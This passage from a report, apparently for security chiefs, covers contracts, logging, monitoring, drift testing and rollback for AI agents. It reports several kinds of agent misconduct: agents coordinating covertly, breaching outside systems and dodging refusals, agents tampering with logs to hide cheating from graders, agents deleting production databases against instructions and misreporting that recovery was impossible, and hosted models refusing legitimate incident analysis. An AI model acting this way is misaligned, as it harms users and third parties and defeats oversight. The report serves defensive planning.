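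This rule is fair when the harm comes from the customer's own choices. OpenAI can't see or stop an engineer giving an agent an administrator's password. The rule is harder to defend when the fault comes from training. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra read Slack messages without permission. If an agent covered by these terms did that while working for a customer, OpenAI could argue that the customer was responsible, even though the customer had neither asked for it nor trained the model.

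A large customer could ask OpenAI to accept responsibility for actions that break the customer's explicit written instructions. OpenAI would probably refuse, because it can't guarantee that its models will follow instructions, and accepting would mean insuring every customer against prompt injection. In practice the customer has to assume that it will pay for any damage its agent causes, which gives it a financial reason to grant the agent less authority.

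The contract allocates liability only between the customer and the vendor. An outsider whose systems the AI agent damages isn't bound by it and may be able to sue either of them.

### Suspension and termination

A vendor can cut off the ticket assistant without breaking its contract. Anthropic may suspend access because of an attack on its services, a breach of its usage rules or a legal prohibition. It may also suspend access if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed suspension on fewer grounds, mainly legal requirements, breaches and security emergencies, and OpenAI promised to try to keep any emergency suspension as narrow as possible.

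The rules on ending the contract have the opposite drawbacks. Anthropic can leave for any reason with 30 days' notice, and the customer can do the same with no notice period. Neither OpenAI nor its customer can leave as easily during the agreed term. If the customer committed to a minimum spend, most kinds of early termination make the unpaid part due immediately.

Thirty days is a short time to replace a tool that analysts use all day. A customer can ask for a longer notice period and for continued service while it switches vendors, but these terms alone won't complete the switch.

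### Buying through another company

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud provider they already use, which can change who holds their data. According to Anthropic, Amazon processes the data on Amazon Bedrock, and Google processes it on the version of Claude that Google manages. Customers of those services need the cloud provider's terms on storage and deletion. Anthropic processes the data on Claude Platform on AWS, which is also available through Amazon, so two teams at the same company could both buy Claude through Amazon and have different companies holding their data.

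Using a model through a cloud provider can keep a customer's content away from the model's developer. Under its terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) didn't expect to have access to their content and received only usage data, such as volume of use. That separation is now weaker for some uses. For example, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic to join the Cyber Verification Program through Google Cloud's Agent Platform. The 30-day retention rule for Covered Models also applies on Bedrock and Google's platform, but there the stored data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

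Other intermediaries may promise less. Cursor lets users turn on the programme's models from its own settings, but states that it is not a party to the programme and takes on none of Anthropic's obligations. A customer should find out which company has made each promise that matters to it, because the company that bills the customer may not be the one required to delete the tickets.

### What the law adds

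Laws can strengthen a customer's position in negotiations, because the customer can't agree to terms that would make it break the law. The strongest example is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Under DORA, their contracts with technology suppliers must state where the supplier will store and process data, oblige the supplier to help with incidents, and give the firm rights to terminate.

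For services that support critical or important functions, DORA also requires that the firm and its regulators have rights of access, inspection and audit, and that the firm have an exit plan and a contractual transition period. OpenAI's yearly inspection of its handling of personal data falls well short of this, so a European bank would need extra terms before it used the standard service for such a function. An assistant that decides which alerts a bank's analysts see could easily count as supporting one, though an assistant that only writes summaries may not.

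New York's financial regulator takes a softer approach. In October 2025 it issued guidance suggesting that the firms it supervises consider contract clauses on acceptable uses of AI and on whether a supplier may train models on their data. The guidance explains existing rules and adds no new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict such training in their standard terms, so the suggestion will probably make more difference with smaller suppliers that have added AI to an existing product.

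Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build AI systems on those models documentation that lets them understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A company that builds its own ticket assistant for use in the EU probably qualifies for this documentation, because the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use as well as those it sells.

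The required documentation includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical means of integrating it and some information about its training data. It doesn't have to include how often instructions hidden in emails succeed, so a CISO who wants that figure has to ask for it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

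### What a customer can negotiate

The published documents show that some terms are negotiable. Anthropic's sales staff can arrange zero data retention, exemptions from the 30-day retention rule and custom agreements on health data. OpenAI sets the contract length and any minimum spend in each customer's order form, and has a separate addendum for health data. Neither vendor publishes the liability terms its largest customers have obtained, so a CISO has no reliable benchmark for the liability cap.

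Incident notice is a sensible place to start, because a wider clause requires little of the vendor unless something goes wrong. Notice of model changes is next, since the customer's test results can otherwise become outdated without anyone knowing. The customer's lawyers will probably want a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality (they may call it a "super-cap"). In the invented example, a cap of ten times the yearly fees would raise the most the company could recover from $24,000 to $240,000, which is still less than half its loss.

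A company that spends $24,000 a year has little bargaining power and may have to choose between the standard terms and another vendor. Under any contract, it can limit the harm from a break-in at the vendor by sending fewer sensitive details.

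## What can monitoring catch after deployment?

A customer can't enforce a promise if it never learns that something went wrong. Approval tests can miss serious faults, as even developers' own tests do. Anthropic studied the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown when it published malicious code, and said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Once the ticket assistant is live, the company depends on its own records to find out what the assistant does.

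### Following one action through the log

Suppose the company lets the assistant lock accounts, subject to a few fixed checks and an analyst's approval. At 9:14 one morning it locks the finance manager's account, and at 9:40 she calls to ask why. The log needs enough detail for the company to answer her.

| Record | Entry in this example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | The model version, its reasoning setting and the vendor's request number | Did the approved configuration do this? |
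| Instructions | Version 14 of the company's instructions | Had an engineer just changed them? |
| Material read | Ticket 48213, with the full text of a forwarded email | Did somebody else's text prompt the action? |
| Tool call | "Lock account", the manager's username and the account system's reply | What did the agent request, and what happened? |
| Identity and credential | The agent's own account, with a credential issued for this ticket | Which agent acted, and with what authority? |
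| Checks and approval | All checks passed, and an analyst approved after three seconds | Did anyone look? |
| Outbound traffic | Connections to the vendor and the account system only | Did the agent do anything the other records omit? |

The email turned out to contain a line of white text asking for the manager's account to be locked. One of the fixed checks required the login system to have separately recorded suspicious activity on the account, and the attacker had met it by typing several wrong passwords that morning. The analyst then approved the request without opening the ticket. With this log, the company can fix the check and deal with the hasty approval. If it had recorded only tool calls, it would have seen a lock that passed every check and might have concluded that the assistant had done well.

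The company could also ask the model why it locked the account, but the model would write that explanation after the fact, and it might not match what happened.

The identity row is easy to get wrong. If the agent uses an analyst's account, the account system will record that the analyst locked out the finance manager. Sharing one credential among several agents causes a similar problem. Many of OpenAI's research workloads were designed to share a credential for the internal package service, and agents used it to build their message board without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in July.

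The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A company can get similar protection by sending each log entry to a separate system where the agent's software can add entries but not edit or delete them.

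### Records that only the vendor has

A company that builds its own assistant on a hosted model can keep every record in the table, because its software assembles each request and runs each tool. The vendor holds the other records, including its safety filters' decisions, which servers handled each request, and usually the model's full chain of thought. Customers often receive only a summary of that reasoning, or none of it.

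The chain of thought may be the most valuable of these. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but it is plausible because the models often wrote explicitly about what they were trying to do. A company running an open-weight model can build an equivalent monitor because it has everything the model writes, but a customer that receives only summaries can't.

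With ready-made chat products, employees type directly into the vendor's application, so the company has no log unless the vendor provides one. OpenAI and Anthropic offer enterprise customers compliance interfaces that let a security team export conversations and records of account activity into its own systems. These interfaces may not cover everything the vendor sells under the same brand. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent that works with files on an employee's computer, and warned in its documentation at launch that the audit logs and the Compliance API did not capture Cowork activity. Anthropic may have changed this since, but a CISO should check coverage for each feature before employees start using it.

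Zero data retention makes the customer's log more important, because the vendor has no copy of the ticket or the summary to send to an investigator. That log may also be the only place where the tickets, the passwords people paste into them and the assistant's summaries are stored together. Preventing the vendor from storing this material gains very little if the customer keeps it forever in a log that every engineer can read, so the log needs its own access limits and deletion date.

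### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The organisations involved in the 2026 incidents took anything from a few days to several months to notice them.

| Incident | When it happened | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | A few days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
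| Anthropic's models in three organisations | From April | A review of old transcripts that began on 23 July | About three months for the earliest |
| AISI's agents on the open internet | 25–28 July | General network monitoring | Up to three days |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian health data portal | June | OpenAI's wider review of its agents' activity in August | At least a month for OpenAI, over two for Australia |

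California's complaint is no longer the only source for the Australian case. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach himself, and that OpenAI acknowledged its models had taken unintended actions on several Australian government sites. The portal holds statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, OpenAI learned of the access in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September.

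AISI's alert was the simplest. Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Tor traffic from a test machine is unusual whatever the reason, so the monitoring tool could flag it without analysing what the agent was doing. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But the agent had already been active for up to three days, and AISI says monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

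OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something in the research environment was scanning for open network ports. OpenAI's responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym evaluation and its improvised message board, but the on-call staff judged the activity acceptable and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Even after the next alert, on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

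OpenAI has since reversed the default and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A customer could copy that rule for its agents with little disruption, because analysts could read the tickets themselves if a ticket agent were paused for an hour.

Anthropic had stored the transcripts of all three incidents, and it found the incidents by the day after it started looking. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months because nobody had searched for signs that real systems were involved. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time and carefully checking every internet connection before the tests would have helped it find the problem sooner.

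All three laboratories ran their tests with weaker monitoring or controls than they used elsewhere. Anthropic ran the models without the monitoring it uses for its released products. OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on its staff's coding agents and paid less attention to research workloads. AISI's test lacked the fine-grained network controls that all its other evaluations already had. Each had reasons for this, but very capable agents did risky work with less oversight as a result.

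The corporate equivalent is a pilot, in which an engineer might connect the ticket agent to a copy of the queue, give it a personal administrator credential to save time, and leave logging until launch. If the copy contains real tickets or can reach the live account system, the pilot needs the same logging as the finished product, particularly since the company knows least about how the agent behaves at this stage.

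Hugging Face had the best detection, though the intruder was in its production systems. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The hosted frontier models the company tried first refused the work because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack logs from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it. A company that plans to investigate incidents with its hosted assistant should first test it on an old attack log.

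The Australian breach suggests another signal that is easy to monitor. Albanese said that the portal repeatedly refused the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. A run of refusals followed by a success should attract attention in any log. A company can count both the requests from outsiders' agents that its systems refuse and the requests from its own agent that other systems refuse. The second count matters because Anthropic found that the victims often noticed nothing. Australia is investigating why its systems did not detect the agent.

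### How well people check what they approve

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. The limited evidence suggests that people approve nearly everything. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention.

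People are also bad at spotting things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Approving an agent's requests is a different task, but an analyst who has seen 200 sensible requests in a row is in much the same position as a volunteer checking bags that rarely contain a tool.

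A company can measure how carefully its analysts check requests before approving them. The log shows how long each approval took. If checking a lockout properly means opening the ticket and the login history, which takes about two minutes, a median approval time of four seconds means that at least half the approvals were made without a proper check. The company can also repeat its pre-launch test with planted errors, using requests that should be refused but have no effect if approved. If it plants 20 over a month and the analysts refuse 12, their catch rate is 60%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. At a 60% catch rate, if the agent makes five wrong requests a month, about two will be approved.

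The CISO's approval should state that catch rate instead of saying "a human approves every action". When the rate is low, asking analysts for fewer approvals often works better than giving them more training. The company could let the agent attach documents without approval, bar it from administrators' accounts, and have analysts review only the few requests in between.

A company can also have a second model review the requests. It won't get tired, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic found that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had wanted. Such a reviewer can reduce the number of requests people see, but the company should test it with planted requests too.

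### The cost of too many alerts

Security teams already receive more alerts than they can handle. Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 security analysts in 2023 and reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. The figures are old, and Vectra has a commercial interest in them because it sells threat detection, but few security teams would say they have spare capacity.

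An AI monitor can easily make this worse. If the ticket agent takes ten actions on each of 400 tickets a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of those 4,000 actions produces 40 false alarms a day, or 280 a week. If the agent does something seriously wrong once a week and the monitor always flags it, only about one alert in 280 is real. After a month, analysts will probably close the alerts as quickly as they approve requests.

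The company will get more from a few rules about things that should never happen. The ticket agent should never connect to an address outside a short list, use a credential other than its own, create an account or try to change the log. Alerts on these events should be rare, and each one warrants a phone call to whoever is on duty. After an intruder spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Someone can make the noisier judgements, such as whether a summary seems odd, by reading a sample each week.

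These rules won't catch an assistant that stays within its permissions and gradually gets worse at ranking tickets.

### When a hosted model changes without notice

A hosted model's behaviour can change even when its name and version don't. Anthropic described a clear case in a September 2025 report on three faults in its own infrastructure. The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code during the period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. The other two faults disrupted how some servers chose each token, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

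Anthropic said it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, and nothing in the report suggests that it did so deliberately. It gave several reasons for the delay. Its standard tests hadn't shown the decline that users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited how many real conversations engineers could read. A contract that locked the model version wouldn't have helped customers, because the version hadn't changed.

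The software around a model can cause the same trouble. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three product changes, one of which lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March. Anthropic said customers using the API directly were unaffected. A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model excessively flattering, even though the update had done well in the company's standard tests.

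Even an improvement can break a customer's software. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A person could ignore the marks, but a program that ran the answer as written would fail. The ticket system might fail in the same way if the assistant began writing "Priority: high" where it used to write "high".

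*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, tested whether outsiders can tell that a provider is serving a different model from the one it advertises. The researchers sent the same prompts many times to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models and compared the answers statistically with those from the original model files. Eleven of the services produced a measurably different spread of answers. The cause might be compression to save money, other settings or a mistake, and the difference doesn't prove that the answers were worse. A customer of a closed model has no original files to compare with, but it can save the answers from its approval tests and compare later ones with those.

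### How many cases reveal a decline

The practical method is to run a fixed set of test cases on a schedule and count the errors. The set can include old tickets with known answers and some hostile emails, and the tests should also check that answers still have the expected format. They should use the same route to the vendor as live tickets and run at different times of day, because Anthropic's faults affected only some servers.

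Small test sets miss moderate declines. Suppose the assistant ranked 95% of tickets correctly when the company approved it, and its accuracy has since fallen to 90%. On 100 tickets, the company would expect about ten errors instead of five, but an assistant still at 95% can easily make seven or eight by chance. The company therefore sets its alarm at a number of errors that such an assistant would rarely reach. The last two columns below come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors.

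| Test tickets | Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm at 95% accuracy | Chance of noticing a fall to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 errors | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 errors | 3% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 errors | 4% | 86% |
| 400 | 28 errors | 5% | 98% |

With 50 tickets, the company would probably miss the decline in any one run. With 200, which is half a day's queue, it would usually notice the decline. A weekly test of 200 would also produce about two false alarms a year, so the company should first respond to an alarm by repeating the test with other tickets held in reserve.

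The table's figures apply only if the company knows the original accuracy was 95%. If that figure comes from a single earlier test, chance affects both results. The company would then need about 340 tickets in each test, drawn separately, for an 80% chance of noticing the fall. Using the same tickets both times usually reduces the number, because the company can count the answers that changed from right to wrong. Running each ticket several times also helps if the model's answers vary from run to run, but 50 tickets repeated four times still cover only 50 situations.

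No practical test would have caught the early stage of Anthropic's routing fault, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, because a set of 200 tickets would have included only one or two misrouted ones. In the worst hour, 16% of requests were misrouted. If the assistant ranked only 75% of those tickets correctly, its overall accuracy would fall from 95% to about 92%, and a 200-ticket test run during that hour would have a little under a 60% chance of detecting the drop. Analysts' reports of strange summaries are a useful second source of evidence, as reports from Claude's users were in 2025.

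An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. Before complaining to the vendor, the company should check its own log for recent changes to the instructions, the tools or the kind of incoming tickets. If it finds none, it can send the vendor the request IDs of the failed cases, which are much easier to investigate than a complaint that the model seems worse.

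## Can the deployment be undone?

If a scheduled test shows that the ticket assistant has got worse, the company may want to stop it, reverse what it did, go back to the version that worked, or replace the vendor. Each option needs its own preparation, so a company that is ready for one may not be ready for the others.

| Reversal | How it works | What the company prepares | What it can't reverse |
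|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Staff revoke its credentials and cancel its queued tasks | A switch the agent can't reach, and someone with authority to use it | Anything the agent finished before the stop |
| Undo its actions | Staff restore earlier values from the log, or lost data from backups | A record of old values, delayed deletion, and backups the agent can't delete | Sent messages, disclosed data, and decisions people took in the meantime |
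| Return to an earlier version | Engineers switch back to the old model with its old instructions | A saved configuration and recent test results for it | The vendor's retirement of the old model |
| Leave the vendor | Another model or the analysts take over | A tested replacement, and copies of the instructions, tests and logs | The vendor's past access to the tickets, and skills the staff have lost |

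### Stopping the agent

Telling the agent to stop may not work, because the instruction is only more text for the model to read. The company needs to cut off the agent's access. For the ticket agent, that means disabling its account, cancelling the tasks in its queue and blocking its connection to the vendor.

Disabling the account may not stop the agent immediately. Many systems issue a token when a user logs in and accept it until it expires, even after the account is disabled. If the tokens last an hour, the agent could keep working for most of that hour. The company can shorten this delay by issuing tokens that last a few minutes, or avoid it by having the ticket system check on every request that the account is still active. It also has to know every credential the agent could use. AISI's later agents, for instance, reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

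A sudden stop can leave a job half finished. The agent may have locked an account but not yet sent the note telling an analyst why, so someone has to read the last few log entries and finish or reverse the job. Meanwhile, new tickets should go straight to the analysts in order of arrival. The person on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking the business owner, because an unnecessary stop only slows ticket ranking for an hour or so.

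### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was trying out a Replit coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway, and posts reproduced by LatestLY show that it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

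Lemkin therefore had a working way to undo the deletion and nearly didn't use it, because he believed the agent. Staff should get their recovery instructions from a tested, written procedure. The missing control was a barrier between the agent's development work and the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was introducing an automatic one.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production data at PocketOS, whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a practice copy of the system) when a credential didn't work. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, according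 to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ignored the project's written instructions against destructive commands, as Chandler (2026) also reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

The command wiped the live database, and the backups seemed to have gone with it because they sat in the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but the recovery could not undo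 the disruption to customers that Saturday.

Several controls were missing. The token gave access to everything in the account, although PocketOS had created it only to manage web addresses. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both men have an interest in defending their companies. Either way, PocketOS had stored a credential without knowing what it could do, a mistake any company could make.

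Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. PocketOS was also lucky compared with another customer, who had lost a volume through the same API eleven days earlier. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

### Making actions reversible

Most of the ticket agent's changes are easy to reverse if the log records both the old and new values. When the agent changes a ticket's priority from "high" to "low", a program can later find the log entry and set the priority back to "high". The program should skip any ticket that an analyst has edited since, or it will undo the analyst's work too. Deletions can be reversed for two days if the agent only marks tickets as deleted and a separate program, whose credentials the agent doesn't have, removes them after that.

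Backups also need separate credentials, and preferably a different company should hold them. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund that managed $124 billion. The fund had copies in more than one Google region, but these didn't protect it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google if it hadn't kept a backup with another company.

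Disclosing data is harder to undo. If the agent emails a password to a stranger, the company can change the password and the stranger's copy becomes useless. It can't do that with a network diagram or an employee's medical note. Correcting a wrong priority can also come too late. If the agent marks an intrusion "low" on Friday and an analyst corrects it on Monday, the intruder has had a weekend inside the network.

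If the system holds the agent's outgoing messages, such as emails, for ten minutes, an analyst can cancel one before it goes out. After that, the company can only send a correction.

The agent shouldn't repair its own mistakes without supervision. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make matters worse. He has a reason to stress the agent's failings, since his employer's API carried out the deletion, but Replit's agent was also wrong about the damage it had done.

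### Going back to an earlier version

Version pinning fixes a deployment to one named model version, so the model doesn't change unless the customer decides to change it. Engineers pin a version by putting its full name in each request. A name ending in "latest" points to whatever version the vendor currently offers under that name, so it is a poor choice for an approved configuration.

To return to an earlier version, engineers restore the old model name together with the instructions and request settings that went with it. The settings matter because a request that worked on the old model can fail on its replacement. Newer Claude models, for example, reject requests that change "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary. The older model may be easier to trick with hidden instructions, so if the company last tested it a year ago, the engineers should repeat the hostile-email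 tests before they rely on it for more than a few days.

A hosted version is available only while the vendor runs it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to the number it keeps available. It has promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models, but that doesn't mean customers can still use them.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. According to its current list, it announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is only three months' notice, although both look like generally available models, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated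 capacity after a shutdown.

Anthropic promises less notice, with a minimum of 60 days in its *Model deprecations*. Claude Opus 4.5 is getting that minimum, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Requests fail after the retirement date. An older copy of the document set a minimum of six months, so Anthropic has cut its notice period by about two-thirds. A customer that needs longer should put the period in its contract.

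Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after launch. A company that moved the ticket assistant from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in October 2026 could expect to be able to switch back until at least 24 July 2027, though Anthropic calls these dates tentative. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages. Anthropic warns cloud customers to check which dates apply to them instead of waiting for an email.

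Some customers will never get the developer's email about a model's retirement because another supplier chose the model. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. If the employee who built a workflow had since moved to another job, the warning may have gone unread.

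Vendors retire their tools as well as their models. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026. A company that kept the assistant's instructions and approval tests only in those services had to move them by then or lose both the configuration and the means of checking a new one.

Pinning a model version doesn't stop the vendor from changing the filters around it. When Claude Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026, it had a new classifier that sent certain requests to the older Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, claimed that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the classifier was intervening too often, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has independently verified that figure, and Anthropic hadn't responded to it. Anthropic did warn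 that the classifier might flag legitimate coding work, and customers couldn't have avoided this by keeping the same model name.

### How customers have lost access

Technical faults are the most familiar reason for losing access to a hosted model, and they usually cause the shortest interruptions. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors for more than ten hours after a routine operating system update disconnected many of the company's servers from its network. Customers had no warning, but they only had to wait for OpenAI to restore service.

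The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted much longer. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to one Russian report, The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*.

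The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann counts 19 days without it (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). Customers that had bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access. But the order named only two models, so a company that had already tested Opus 4.8 on its tickets could have switched to it without finding a new vendor.

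Future orders may put more work on customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says that developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of AI users. A multinational company with such controls might keep the assistant for its American analysts and lose it for everyone else.

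Customers can also lose access because of business decisions and political disputes. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor's new owner was related to one of OpenAI's rivals, though Cursor had done nothing wrong as a customer.

In February 2026 the US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department had up to six months to phase them out. It also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The label could also affect private companies, since a defence contractor might have to abandon a model it was satisfied with.

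| Interruption | Cause | Warning | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI outage, June 2025 | A faulty update | None | More than ten hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A government order | Perhaps 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for customers | 19 days |
| Cursor and OpenAI, August 2026 | A change of owner | About 11 weeks | Meant to be permanent |
| Defense Department and Anthropic, February 2026 | A dispute over permitted uses | Up to six months | Meant to be permanent |

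A plan built only for a day's outage would have covered only one of the four cases. Four cases are not enough to estimate how often a typical customer will lose access.

### When the service works but the model refuses

A hosted model can also be running normally but refuse a task, as hosted models did when asked to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. No vendor's status page would have listed those refusals as an outage. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 in-house, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in the logs on its own systems, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania notes.

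GLM 5.2 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory. SMARTmania reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a summit in Dublin that companies using Chinese models risk their security and should choose Western ones for cyber work. She was recommending products like her employer's, but her concern has some basis, because a downloaded model could contain a fault that no test finds. However, a model that only reads logs on a machine with no internet connection cannot send them anywhere. Hugging Face could also limit what the model did, whereas it could do nothing about a hosted model's refusal during an emergency.

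If a hosted model refuses to analyse an old attack log in a trial, the investigation team can apply for a programme that relaxes the filters or prepare a local model. Either will probably take too long to arrange during a real attack.

### Few vendors and shared weaknesses

A few companies develop the leading hosted models, and they rent computers from a few cloud providers, so two vendors may fail together. Suppose each vendor is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. But if outages at a shared cloud provider cause a tenth of each vendor's downtime, both will be down at once for at least 8.8 hours.

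A shared supplier may be hard to see. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. A Railway customer with no Google contract could still have lost its service.

A main model and its fallback can also depend on the same government. A European company that used Anthropic and kept OpenAI in reserve would still have had a model to use in June 2026, but a broader American order could have cut off both. An open-weight model that the company had already downloaded would keep running. For each fallback, a CISO should therefore list the developer, the cloud provider and the country whose government could stop the service, and check whether the main model shares any of them.

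### Choosing a fallback

The ticket assistant could fall back on another vendor's model, an open-weight model or the analysts themselves.

| | Second vendor | Open-weight model | Manual process |
|---|---|---|---|
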